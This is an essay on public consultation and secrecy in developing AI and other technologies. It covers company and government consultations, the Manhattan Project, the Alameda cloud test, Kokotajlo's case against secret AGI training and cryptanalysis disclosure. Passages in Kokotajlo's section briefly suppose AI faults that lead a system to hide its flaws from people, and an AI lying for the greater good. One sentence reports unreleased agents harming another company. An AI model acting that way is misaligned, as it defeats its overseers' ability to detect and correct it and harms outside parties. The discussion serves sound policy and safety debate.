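If 95% of one group and 60% of the other agreed with a statement, it would score 0.57 and fail, because the cut-off was about 0.72. If support was equal in both groups, a statement needed about 85% in each to pass.

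*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal paper, calls the process a kind of majority rule. The scoring does stop a large group from outvoting a smaller one, but it protects only minorities that vote differently enough to form their own group. Blind users, for example, might be scattered across both groups, and a rule could pass even if they all opposed it.

Anthropic trained one model on a constitution based on public input and another on its own constitution. The first model showed less bias across nine social categories and did about as well in language and mathematics. This is good evidence that a company can use public input without making its product worse.

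The effect on the actual product was much smaller. Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family* (March 2024) credits the exercise with one new principle, that Claude should be understanding of people with disabilities and accessible to them. The company says the principle reduced stereotyping. Many of the public's other ideas resembled rules Anthropic already had, so counting new principles understates how much the public and the company agreed. But nobody had promised participants that any particular level of support would get a rule adopted for Claude.

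Anthropic got help with its 2026 constitution from outside experts in fields such as law, psychology and philosophy, according to ITPro's *What Anthropic's constitution changes mean for the future of Claude*. These experts can point out a badly reasoned rule but can't speak for the public.

### OpenAI and Meta

In May 2023, OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in what it called democratic inputs to AI, and said the results wouldn't bind it. OODA Loop reported that the grants led to a new Collective Alignment team, whose job was to build public input into OpenAI's products. By February 2025, the company had run pilot studies with about 1,000 people, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*.

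The Model Spec is OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company surveyed about 1,000 people in 19 countries on that behaviour. For each of five to 20 prompts that OpenAI had chosen, participants ranked four possible answers and explained their ranking, without having read the Model Spec. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to its reading of the document, and its rankings agreed with the participants' about 80% of the time.

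That figure may make the document look a little better than it is. OpenAI acknowledges that it had already trained the ranking model on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how the model interpreted the rules. People might also have objected to a rule that none of the chosen prompts involved.

Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes, and OpenAI's staff decided which to adopt. They didn't ask the participants whether the proposals matched what they had meant. OpenAI also said it was less likely to adopt changes to rules near the top of its hierarchy, so the public had the least influence over the rules that override the others.

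OpenAI adopted some proposals, postponed others and rejected the rest. *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), by the AI services company OwnYourAI, reports that one change replaced permission for "general persuasive political content" with permission for political content meant for a broad or unspecified audience, whatever the politician or party. Both versions forbid exploiting the characteristics of particular people to manipulate them. By this account, OpenAI made an existing rule clearer and rejected a more consequential request to allow political messages tailored to individuals. It had a good reason to reject that request, since a person who wants help writing to a neighbour may not have considered what a campaign could do with millions of such messages.

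Meta has used longer discussions in its Community Forums, which it runs with Stanford University. A broad sample of people read balanced material, talk in small groups and question experts. In October 2023, 1,545 people in Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States discussed the principles that should guide chatbots. Most accepted chatbots acting somewhat like humans or remembering past conversations, as long as users knew about it. Meta treated the results as general guidance, so it is hard to connect them to a particular rule.

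| Exercise | Who took part | What they did | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 1,002 American adults | Proposed rules and voted on them | One principle in Claude 3's constitution |
| OpenAI grants, 2023 | Ten outside teams | Tried out ways to collect public input | OpenAI formed a team |
| Meta, 2023 | 1,545 people in four countries | Discussed principles for chatbots | General guidance for Meta |
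| OpenAI, 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked chatbot answers | Some rules, including clearer wording on political content |

These exercises covered how a chatbot should behave, not whether or when a company should release one. A participant who thought OpenAI should wait a year before launching its next model had no way to register that opinion. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) includes the principle that humanity should control both how people use AI and how they shape its behaviour. The 2025 exercise gave a small number of people some influence over that behaviour.

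### ChatGPT's adult mode

OpenAI heard from outsiders about whether ChatGPT should offer erotica to adults, a controversial feature that Altman announced in October 2025. According to OwnYourAI, a large share of participants in the collective alignment study favoured the idea. But OpenAI had noted a weakness in their answers, since they had judged erotica without having to consider children's safety or users' emotional dependence on a chatbot.

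That same month, OpenAI set up a council of outside advisers on well-being. Its *Expert council on well-being and AI* lists psychologists and a former paediatrician among the members. The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the council unanimously opposed the erotic mode in January 2026. The advisers expected some users to become unhealthily dependent and minors to get around the age check.

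OpenAI delayed the launch of "Adult Mode" twice and then shelved it indefinitely in March, after staff and investors as well as the advisers objected, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* also reports that the age check mistook about 12% of minors for adults.

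Nobody outside the company can say how much the council's vote contributed to the decision. The advisers had been right about the age check, but the company decided two months after their vote, when it also had investors to satisfy. The case does show that outsiders can give conflicting advice, since following the 1,000 participants would have meant launching the feature that the council wanted stopped.

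### Three governments ask about AI

Governments have also asked for comments on AI policy. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares consultations in the United States, Colombia and Australia. Each government published the comments it received, except confidential ones, so outsiders could compare them with what the government did next.

| | United States | Colombia | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
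| Subject | AI models with published weights | A national plan for ethical AI | Safe and responsible AI |
| Open for comments | Five weeks, 2024 | Nine days, 2024 | Nine weeks, 2023 |
| Responses | 326 | 73 | 510 |
| Government's next step | Report in July | Final plan six days later | Interim response after five months |

Colombia's consultation looks the most like a formality. The science ministry had released its draft plan two days before the consultation opened but didn't attach it to the call for comments, and one respondent complained that it was hard to find. More than half of the responses came from academics. The ministry told Aaronson and Moreno that its staff had analysed the comments and used them to improve the plan, but the final version kept the draft's structure and content and didn't mark any changes. Six days was probably too little time to reconsider the plan.

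In the United States, the NTIA, the government's telecommunications agency, asked nine main questions with 52 sub-questions, and most people answered only a few. Anonymous commenters strongly favoured open models, and the agency's report recommended against restricting these models for the time being. However, the NTIA didn't show how the comments had affected its conclusion. Several large companies wanted the same result, and the agency might have reached it without the consultation.

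Australia did better. It held a virtual town hall with 345 people and 11 smaller meetings, and its interim response linked specific concerns to specific measures. For example, after some submitters asked for specialist oversight, the government set up a temporary expert group to advise on safeguards. The group worked until September 2024.

Aaronson and Moreno still concluded that none of the three governments had been responsive, because none had really changed its policy. That seems harsh on Australia, which had at least set up an advisory group that comments had asked for. However, the group is a modest concession, since the government can ignore its advice too.

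Many people doubt that their government will act on what they say. Aaronson and Moreno cite a survey by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, in which only 32% of people thought their government was likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation.

### Kidneys

Public consultation can change an algorithm, given enough time. In the early 2000s, American patients and doctors worried that the system for allocating donated kidneys was unfair. The system took into account how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain, and critics thought it might discriminate against older patients or miss urgent cases.

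*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) describes how patients, experts and advocates argued over several rounds of proposals. The 20-year process produced a new algorithm that weighs ten factors, and both doctors and patient groups praised it.

The people consulted had a draft to criticise and could come back to see whether the next one was better. They were also arguing about a single rule that one system would apply, so it was clear what would have to change to meet an objection. An AI company could copy that arrangement for a narrow rule, such as when a chatbot should alert a parent, though a developer that releases several models a year won't spend two decades on it.

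### The mathematicians

Some of the people most affected by a new AI capability object without waiting to be asked. In September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems, but objected that companies were treating famous problems as a test of their models, when mathematicians solve them mainly to understand something.

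Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff (2026) surveyed 268 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers in mathematics for *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math*. About 70% thought their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen in the previous couple of months. Almost all of them answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results at once.

OpenAI's statement *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* followed later that month. Mathematicians who responded to it could influence future releases, but not the one that had just happened. The medallists had written their own declaration and three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had run the survey, so neither was a consultation by OpenAI. Even if the company sought advice privately before October, it can't have assumed the profession agreed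 after 25 of the most eminent mathematicians had objected in public.

Consulting people before release rather than after matters more here than it would for most software. OpenAI can retrain a chatbot that flatters its users, but no one can reverse the effect of a model solving an open research problem. A doctoral student who has spent three years on that problem may suddenly lose the thesis.

OpenAI could have asked mathematicians a fairly narrow question beforehand, such as whether to publish everything at once or first warn people working on the same problems. Their answers might well have differed. Someone whose work depends on one of the results would want it immediately, and withholding a correct proof for long is hard to justify. But a few weeks' notice would have caused OpenAI little trouble, and either answer could have changed what it did on 6 October.

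### AI agents that stand in for people

Developers say they don't have time to consult a whole profession, let alone the public. In November 2026, Anthis, Burke and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed a faster method in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They tested AI agents that each interview one person and then argue for that person's views in a discussion with other agents. Another AI model writes the resulting policy.

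The researchers first asked the agents to represent simulated people and write rules for large groups of AI agents working together. In 1,000 discussions, the agents reached agreement as early as the procedure allowed, and the simulated people were easily satisfied, which would make them convenient for a company seeking quick approval.

To create real disagreement, the researchers switched to a task in which agents together divided 100% of a budget between four priorities, such as limits on government surveillance and consent for the use of personal data. They measured a person's influence by how close the group's budget came to the one that person wanted. If someone wanted a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10, and the group chose 25 for each, the differences would add up to 40. Half of that is 20, so the similarity score would be 100 − 20 = 80.

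In almost 6,000 of these discussions, agents had more influence when they spoke later, stated a preference in numbers, or had instructions to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 got their way more often than agents based on other models. Two people with equally strong opinions could therefore have unequal influence because one of them knew how to instruct an agent or had a better one.

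The researchers then recruited 746 Americans, who tried three methods in random order. In one, they themselves joined a discussion with four AI agents. In another, an agent spoke for them. In the third, a single AI model interviewed them and wrote the policy alone. Their average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 when they took part directly, 6.9 when an agent spoke for them and 6.1 with the single model.

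Anthis and colleagues report that the agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single model and direct participation, as measured by a separate questionnaire. When people compared the methods side by side on the ten-point scale, the agents closed only a little over half of the gap. They closed 82% of the gap in fairness.

Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately, but one felt that theirs had been "steamrolled". About 80% were at least moderately worried that people could manipulate such a system. Participating directly also changed people's preferences slightly more than sending an agent did, which favours direct participation if discussion is partly meant to let people reconsider.

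Tessler and colleagues describe the Habermas Machine, an AI system that helps groups write joint statements. Members write down their opinions, and the system drafts many possible statements, predicts how each member would rank them, and shows the group the most promising ones. The members vote, criticise the winner and vote again on a revised version. In experiments, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and groups ended up less divided. The system can misjudge what people would accept, but members can correct it through their criticism and votes.

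Anthis and colleagues recommend using agents to extend human participation, not to replace it. Agents could be useful when a developer would otherwise consult nobody, for instance when it has to settle dozens of minor rules in a week. But the practitioners whom Groves and Kallina interviewed already had plenty of opinions to pass on, and had trouble getting managers to act on them. Agents can deliver many more opinions to the same managers, but the experiment couldn't test what managers would do with them, because its budget was imaginary.

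## What secrecy does to consultation

All these exercises, from the GM debate to the AI agents, gave people something to react to. When a developer keeps a system secret, outsiders can't object to it or ask for changes because they don't know it exists, and faster ways of collecting opinions don't help.

Some insiders know about the technology and may have the same worries the public would, but employment contracts, confidentiality agreements and sometimes secrecy laws stop them from speaking openly. Selected testers often sign similar agreements.

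Many secrets come out eventually, but often only after the developer has spent the money or signed up customers. People can complain then, but there may be little left to decide. The delay makes Collingridge's dilemma of control worse, because outsiders miss the early period when changes are easy.

### Four reasons for keeping quiet

A developer can withhold details that are dangerous in themselves, such as the steps for exploiting a software flaw, and still announce that the danger exists, how serious it is and what people should do. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI that did most of this. Unreleased models had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies kept their methods secret but urged everyone to move faster to newer encryption, which doesn't share those weaknesses.

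Companies also keep secrets from their rivals. A competitor could profit from knowing a launch date, the cost of a model or the source of its training data. It would gain much less from learning that another company plans to release a tool that imitates voices, especially if the competitor is working on one too. OpenAI described Voice Engine publicly without releasing it, and companies can usually be as open about a product's purpose, likely effects and testing plan.

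Governments want to keep some capabilities from hostile states. That can justify hiding how a system works and how well it performs, but a foreign government learns little of military value from knowing who makes the decisions, what rules they follow, and whom they must consult. By that standard, American officials could publish a good deal of their secret framework for reviewing frontier models.

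The last reason for secrecy is fear of a backlash, and it is much harder to defend than the other three, which are about keeping information from people who might misuse it. Developers who fear a backlash withhold information from people who might object, and consultation is supposed to find out what those people think. A developer can fairly wait until it has a definite plan, because an early rumour may alarm people about something that never happens. But organisations seldom admit that they fear a backlash, and they can usually cite one of the other reasons instead.

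### The atomic bomb

In the spring of 1945 the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build an atomic bomb, was close to success. Harry Truman learned its details only after he became president that April. On 1 June the Interim Committee, a small group of officials and advisers, recommended using the bomb against Japan as soon as possible and without warning.

Some of the project's scientists in Chicago disagreed. Seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck, finished a report on 11 June. They proposed that the United States first demonstrate the bomb in a desert or on a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, as the wartime allies called themselves. They thought a surprise attack would cost America the trust of other countries and start an arms race, while a demonstration might open the way to international control of atomic weapons.

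The Franck Report also questioned whether Americans would approve of being the first to use such a weapon if they knew what it did. Nobody could ask them, because both the report and the bomb were secret.

Franck took the report to Washington but didn't get to see Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, four physicists who advised the Interim Committee, considered whether a demonstration could work. On 16 June they replied that they could propose none that was likely to end the war and saw "no acceptable alternative to direct military use". They acknowledged that their colleagues were divided, and said scientists had no special competence in the political and military questions.

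The four physicists may well have been right to doubt that a demonstration would end the war. The bomb could have failed in front of its audience, and Japan did not surrender at once even after the destruction of Hiroshima. But they mainly answered a question about ending the war, while Franck's group was at least as worried about what would happen afterwards. Diplomats or members of Congress might have given that concern more weight.

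Leo Szilard, who had also signed the Franck Report, then wrote a petition to Truman. In the final version, dated 17 July, he and 69 other scientists in Chicago asked the president not to use the bomb unless Japan had learned the detailed terms of surrender and refused them. Szilard also tried to collect signatures at Los Alamos, where the project designed the bomb, but Oppenheimer discouraged this.

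A poll of 150 scientists in Chicago that month had also found divided opinions. About 46% chose a "military demonstration in Japan" followed by another chance to surrender, and only 15% chose the most militarily effective use. "Military demonstration" was ambiguous, because it could include an attack on a city.

Szilard had to send the petition through the project's own officials, who had already made up their minds, because anyone outside would have needed clearance to read it. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, kept it until 1 August, then passed it to Stimson's office. Truman was abroad, and there is no sign that he saw it before the attack on Hiroshima on 6 August.

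### The Alameda cloud test

In 2024, University of Washington researchers set up a machine to spray tiny droplets of salt water from the deck of the USS Hornet, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. Similar machines might one day cool the planet by making clouds over the sea reflect more sunlight, an idea known as marine cloud brightening. The researchers wanted to see how the spray behaved in open air and did not expect to affect the weather.

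They didn't tell the city. The mayor, Marilyn Ezzy Ashcraft, found out from the *New York Times*.

Over 400 internal documents, released by the university after a records request, give a fairly clear idea of why. *Researchers quietly planned a major test to dim sunlight, records show* (Hiar, 2025) quotes a text message from August 2023, before a meeting with museum officials. The sender wanted help with an air-quality review but wrote, "I'd avoid scaring them overly." The team left relations with city leaders to the museum.

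That November, a publicity adviser told the team not to mention the Alameda test to a visiting reporter from National Public Radio. According to NPR, the researchers did discuss it with the reporter, who covered it five months later. Meanwhile, the team had shared its science plan with colleagues at two federal agencies and warned donors about possible "public perception challenges". The secrecy did not protect dangerous details or preserve a lead over rivals.

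The city halted the test in May, saying that it broke the museum's lease. Hiar reports that the experiment was supposed to run for months but had lasted about 20 minutes. Alameda Post's *Council Votes Unanimously to End Climate Experiment* reports that the programme's director, Sarah Doherty, told the council that the team had sprayed on six days for less than three minutes at a time. These accounts could both be right if 20 minutes was the total spraying time.

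Experts hired by the city found that the spray posed "little to no risk in the community or to wildlife". City staff suggested conditions under which the test could continue, including air monitors and limits on its hours. In the early hours of 5 June, the council unanimously refused to let it continue. Councilmember Malia Vella said that approving the test after the fact would reward the lack of disclosure. Ashcraft thought the researchers had given insufficient and sometimes conflicting information.

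The council might have approved the test if the team had asked first, since its own experts saw little danger. It might also have refused sooner, because many of the people who spoke at the meeting opposed any attempt to alter the climate, and earlier notice wouldn't have changed their minds.

The documents also describe a much larger experiment over about 3,900 square miles of ocean, possibly off North America, Chile or Africa. A 2023 plan included in a funding request estimated that the two experiments would cost $10 million to $20 million in total. Alameda's residents were considering a few minutes of salt spray without knowing what the researchers might do next. Ashcraft had asked at the council meeting where the technology was "leading to".

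In SRM360's *New Details Emerge on Cancelled Outdoor SRM Experiment in Alameda* (2025), Doherty "categorically" denies that the team was working towards such an experiment. She says the plan described hypothetical studies based on already published work, and points out that museum visitors could watch the test and ask questions. But she accepts that the team was too cautious and waited too long to tell the wider public.

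Publishing an idea in a scientific journal discloses it, but a mayor is unlikely to see it there. The team also went beyond a thought experiment by using the plan to ask for money, though nobody had approved the ocean test.

David Keith, who helped lead SCoPEx, a Harvard geoengineering project that also ended after local opposition, makes a broader objection. If researchers need large-scale consensus before studying any controversial topic, he said, "I think that means we don't research topics." This is a strong argument against requiring consensus, but a much weaker one against telling people about the research. The two are hard to separate in practice, because a city council with the power to refuse a project may use it once it is told.

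Secrecy didn't protect the research either. Soon after the vote, Doherty told colleagues that access to federal aircraft "isn't going to happen any time soon". Shaun Fitzgerald, who directs a climate research centre at Cambridge, contrasts Alameda with projects on the Great Barrier Reef and in northern Canada, where researchers involved local and Indigenous people before experimenting and were able to go ahead.

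### Kokotajlo's case against secret training

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the forecasting group AI Futures Project, applies the lesson of the Manhattan Project to AI in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines AGI as a system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He expects a company's leaders to keep such a system secret for months while using it to build more powerful ones, because they will fear that the public will turn against them, that competitors will race harder, and that the government might shut them down.

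Only a few dozen people would then be checking whether the system was trustworthy, and an even smaller group of executives and White House officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Kokotajlo thinks this group would probably make a catastrophic mistake. Some faults would lead an AI system to stop people from noticing or fixing them, and in a system more capable than its developers, even one such fault could be disastrous. If the system worked as intended, the same few people could use it to gain unprecedented power.

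He compares this with the physicists who worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. They did the calculations, argued for a while and decided it was safe. He expects AI developers to have similar arguments with "fewer calculations and more speculation".

Many of the decisions on Kokotajlo's list aren't technical. They include whether the AI should obey the government or the company when the two disagree, whether it should ever lie for the greater good or report its own developers, and what the developers should do if it complains of mistreatment. Most people could offer a view on these questions without understanding how AI training works, and the group making the decisions would have no special authority on them.

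Kokotajlo used to think openness would make things worse, because rivals would see a company's progress and cut corners to catch up. He changed his mind after concluding that they were already racing about as hard as they could. He also expects China's government to find out about the progress through spying, whether or not the American public does. Soviet spies learned about the Manhattan Project while it was being kept secret from Congress.

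His proposals go a long way beyond current practice:

- Chief executives would promise publicly not to train AGI in secret.
- Once a model reached agreed scores on certain tests, its developer would publish the best results of its internal systems.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model that the company still used internally.
- The company would publish a safety case, meaning an argument with evidence that the public is not in danger, and invite comments on it.
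- Employees could criticise the safety case in public without asking permission.

None of this requires publishing a model's weights, so terrorists wouldn't get a copy. Kokotajlo accepts that some bad actors would learn some things sooner, but he thinks having 10 to 1,000 times as much brainpower studying the models would be worth it.

His answer to the objection that disclosure helps rivals is convincing when the rival is a state with good spies, but less so for smaller companies and criminal groups, which may have none. Even a bare test score can help them by showing that something is possible and so worth trying to copy. A company could reduce this risk by reporting results in broad bands, though outside safety researchers would then learn less too.

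A reader commenting on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* objected that openness wouldn't spread power, because whoever sets the system's goals would still hold it. The reader added that the government might take over if a developer did go public, and doubted that any existing method could combine everyone's preferences fairly. Kokotajlo, who wrote the piece, partly agrees. He expects the same small group to make the decisions even under his proposals, but hopes it would at least hear from a wider range of people first.

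### How long a capability stays hidden

Kokotajlo guessed that, when he was writing, three to nine months typically passed between a new capability's first appearance and its public announcement. GPT-4 fits that range, since OpenAI released it about seven months after training it.

In 2026 the delay looked different, because Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April, long before most people could use it. In late July, *Some thoughts about Anthropic’s new cryptanalysis results* (Green, 2026) described Mythos as "(still) unreleased" while discussing two attacks on encryption methods that Mythos had produced, although the public had the more restricted Fable 5 by then.

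Announcing a model early is better for consultation than saying nothing, because people can then ask what it is for and who has it, even if they can't try it and have to rely on the developer's description.

The encryption weaknesses that the two companies disclosed in December are a less encouraging case. Their researchers found the weaknesses "in recent months", and the companies reported them to the US government. They chose not to publish exact dates, plausibly because dates might help an attacker work out which model or method was responsible. But outsiders therefore can't tell whether the delay was three weeks or nine months.

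During that delay, a company's own staff may be using the model every day. Anthropic and OpenAI say they are strengthening the safeguards on both their internal and commercial models to stop the models from helping develop new attacks on widely used encryption. The public has little way to check this. California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but exempts these summaries from the state's public-records law.

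Internal systems can also affect outsiders directly, as unreleased OpenAI agents did when they harmed another company in July 2026.

### The right to warn

If a company won't disclose a danger, its employees may be the only people who can. In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously. The signers complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from raising concerns with anyone except the companies that might be ignoring them.

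"A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", a 2024 open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, asked the companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to give employees an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and a qualified independent organisation. It also asked them to let staff discuss risks openly, provided staff protected trade secrets, and not to retaliate against employees who went public after the other channels failed.

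Kokotajlo had left OpenAI that spring and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. After the terms became public in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares. Few employees would risk so much money without knowing how it would turn out.

SB 53 now protects employees whose jobs include managing the gravest safety risks when they report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't protect them for telling a newspaper or the people in danger. Szilard had a similar choice of whom to tell in 1945, although a state attorney general is much more independent of an AI company than Groves was of the Manhattan Project.

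Kokotajlo worries that telling only the White House could make matters worse. A president who already knows about a secret project, and has agreed that it must stay secret, may see a whistleblower as a traitor. He also expects companies to need fewer people as AI takes over their research, which would leave fewer who could warn anyone. Those who spoke out would still have to convince a public that has heard many exaggerated claims about AI.

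### The cryptographers' panel

A developer can take a middle course between telling everyone and telling only officials by showing its results to independent experts who are free to publish their own opinion. Anthropic tried this on a small scale with HAWK, a method for signing digital documents that was a candidate for an American standard. According to *AI Cryptanalysis / Post-Quantum Standards*, Anthropic shared its attack with HAWK's designers in June 2026 and coordinated the announcement with them. The designers, who had had weeks to check the mathematics, withdrew HAWK within 17 hours of the attack becoming public in July.

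In November an unreleased Anthropic model produced results on lattice cryptography, which includes the encryption governments are adopting to resist future quantum computers. Nobody was relying yet on HAWK, a lattice-based signature scheme, but if the results had broken the new standards, banks and governments would have needed to know before attackers did.

*Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by the Cryptography Incident Review Group, states that Anthropic shared a collection of mathematical results with several of the group's members on 16 November. Two weeks later, Anthropic published its papers and the group published its assessment.

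It is less clear when the group began. The public first heard of it over the weekend before publication. Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*, found a website listing 21 members, all serving in a personal capacity, and a statement marked forthcoming. A security engineer at Anthropic had drawn attention to the site but said it was "not an Anthropic group".

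More detail comes from Basis Desk's *Anthropic Delayed Lattice Papers Twice, Justin Drake Says* (2026), an AI-written summary of an interview with Drake, an Ethereum Foundation researcher. He said two cryptographers at the Swiss university EPFL had started the initiative and about 20 lattice specialists met at MIT. Anthropic then gave them roughly 26 results. It eventually published four papers, but each may contain several results, so the numbers don't show that it held anything back.

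The group concluded that Anthropic's main attack would need a large quantum computer and, even against the weakest versions of the new standards, far more than 2^1,000 operations, a number with about 300 digits. The best attacks already known would need far less computation and are still far from practical. But the group expected the new attack to improve, and recommended choosing the highest security level each application could support and designing systems so that engineers could quickly replace a broken method.

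It also asked AI companies to share what they had tried, which systems had resisted attack and how much effort they had put in. If a company reports only successful attacks, outsiders can't tell whether everything else is safe or untested.

The arrangement led to rumours that an AI company had broken the encryption that protects bank accounts and private messages. Drake blamed leaks, saying that too many people were included and that they discussed the results on Slack, an ordinary workplace chat service. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, had to tell customers that it had seen no evidence of an immediate threat. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When Encryption Algorithms Are Put to the Test*, notes the irony that a group set up to give calm advice added to the speculation merely by appearing.

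Knodel concludes that responsible communication sometimes means waiting, and two weeks of silence was reasonable here. But a group that had been public for a year and had published its rules would have caused much less excitement. CIRG's website didn't explain how the group chose cases or whether it had any formal authority. Drake said the organisers hope to create a more permanent body, ideally an independent non-profit.

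CIRG also had a narrow role and membership. Its members could judge the mathematics and advise on how to announce it. It wasn't their job to decide whether Anthropic should be using AI to search for such attacks, and the group had no seats for hospitals or banks that would have to replace their systems. Its strength was that people who understood the results could publish an opinion under their own names.

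The federal response to the separate weaknesses in encryption already in use shows what can happen without such an opinion. On 2 December three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency, said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA alone issued a notice calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements.

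Both notices could be accurate if the weaknesses are serious but hard to exploit soon. An independent panel could have explained that, or corrected it, without naming the affected method. But each extra member might leak, and a leak would do far more harm with encryption that people already depend on. A panel of five or six using secure communications would be easier to justify than one of 21 using Slack.

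### What to disclose during training

CIRG saw results only after a model had produced them. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (Belfield, 2025) considers what a developer could disclose earlier. It starts from promises that sixteen AI companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The companies said they would assess risks before and during training and be open about how they did it, unless openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They also said they would share more with trusted bodies such as their home governments.

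| Information | How outsiders could use it | Reason to hold some of it back |
|---|---|---|
| Expected start and end of training | Schools, job centres and testers could prepare | Rivals could guess the launch date |
| Amount of computing power | Estimate capability and see which rules apply | It suggests the model's cost |
| Description of the training data | Check for biological data that might add dangerous abilities | Good sources are valuable and may invite lawsuits |
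| Expected capabilities and risks | Prepare, and later compare the forecast with the result | It shows rivals how good the model will be |
| Plans for monitoring during training | Judge whether the company would notice a surprise | Details could expose security weaknesses |
| Location, owner and energy source of the computers | Know who is responsible and estimate emissions | An exact location could help an attacker |
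| Security measures | Judge whether thieves could steal the model | Details would help the thieves |
| Who will test the model, with what resources and for how long | See whether the testing is serious | Very little |

Belfield doesn't draw a fixed line between public and private information for most of these. A company would have to weigh the benefit each time. It could say publicly that its security protections meet its commitments and give the details only to the government.

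The first four items are more useful together, because the amount of computing power, the length of training and the size of the dataset should roughly match the capability the company predicts. If they don't, officials or outside researchers can ask why. Disclosure should also take little extra work, because a company planning such an expensive project already has this information.

Publishing the list counts as informing on Arnstein's ladder, which ranks below consultation. A company could publish the whole list and ignore every reply, but people would still have something to reply to. For example, translators who learned in March that a much better model was due in September could ask for a meeting in April.

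The list does not cover internal deployment, so a developer could finish training on the announced date and then use the model privately for as long as it liked. But people would at least know when to start asking about it. If the company also published the date its staff began using the model, nobody would have to rely on guesses like Kokotajlo's three to nine months.

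## What consultation costs and who may refuse

Once people know that a release is coming, someone has to decide how long to wait for their answers. Waiting has a cost, because people who would benefit from the technology go without it in the meantime. A delay for consultation is worth this cost when

Δp × H > B × t

where Δp is how much the consultation lowers the probability of harm, H is the size of the harm, B is the benefit lost per month and t is the number of months lost.

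Suppose a new AI model would bring 1 unit of benefit a month, consultation would take two months, and the feared harm is 200 units. The delay would forgo 2 units of benefit, so consultation is worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of harm by more than one percentage point (2/200). If the harm were only 20 units, consultation would have to cut the probability by more than ten percentage points.

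A reduction of one percentage point is harder to achieve than it sounds, because consultation prevents a harm only if the harm would otherwise have happened, someone identifies the cause, and the developer fixes it. Suppose the model has a 5% chance of causing the harm, consultation has a 50% chance of revealing the cause, and the developer acts on half of what it hears. The probability of harm then falls by 0.05 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1.25 percentage points, which is just enough to justify the delay. If the developer acts on only a quarter of what it hears, the probability falls by about 0.6 points and the delay isn't worth it.

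Only extra months count as delay. A two-month public consultation on GPT-4, for example, could have run while experts were testing it.

Nobody knows Δp, and estimates of H for a new technology may differ by a factor of a thousand. The formula also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people, so it can't be used to rebut the moral case for consent. It is still useful for finding out what people disagree about. Someone who opposes a delay may think the harm is unlikely, or may doubt that consultation would prevent it.

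### When a rival launches first

Developers often object that a competitor won't wait even if they do. Suppose consultation would cut the probability of harm by two percentage points, so the delay would prevent 4 units of expected harm at a loss of 2 units. Suppose also that a rival releases a similar model after one month without consulting anyone.

People now lose only 1 unit from the delay, because they can use the rival's model in the second month. However, that model can cause the same harm. If the rival's launch cancels three-quarters of the reduction in risk, the consultation saves 1 unit, which only offsets the loss from the delay. If the launch cancels all of the reduction, people have waited a month without becoming any safer. The delay could even increase the risk if the rival is less careful and keeps the customers it wins.

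Companies have a reason to find this argument more convincing than the public should. A company loses business when a customer switches to a rival, but the rival may serve that customer just as well.

The argument also depends on how close the rival is, since a two-month delay changes little if the nearest competitor is a year behind. Companies may also be hurrying partly because they expect each other to hurry. The forecasters OpenAI asked about GPT-4 thought a six-month delay would ease the race. A developer that publishes what it learns from a consultation can also reduce the risk from its rival's model, if the rival fixes the same fault.

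A rule requiring every developer to consult for two months would restore the original sum, with 4 units saved and 2 lost. No developer could win customers by skipping the consultation, but the public would bear the full loss from the delay because no similar model would be available elsewhere in the meantime. The rule would therefore need a threshold exempting models that could do little harm. It would also have to cover developers abroad, because an American rule that left close Chinese competitors free to launch would bring back much of the original problem.

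### Target Malaria in Burkina Faso

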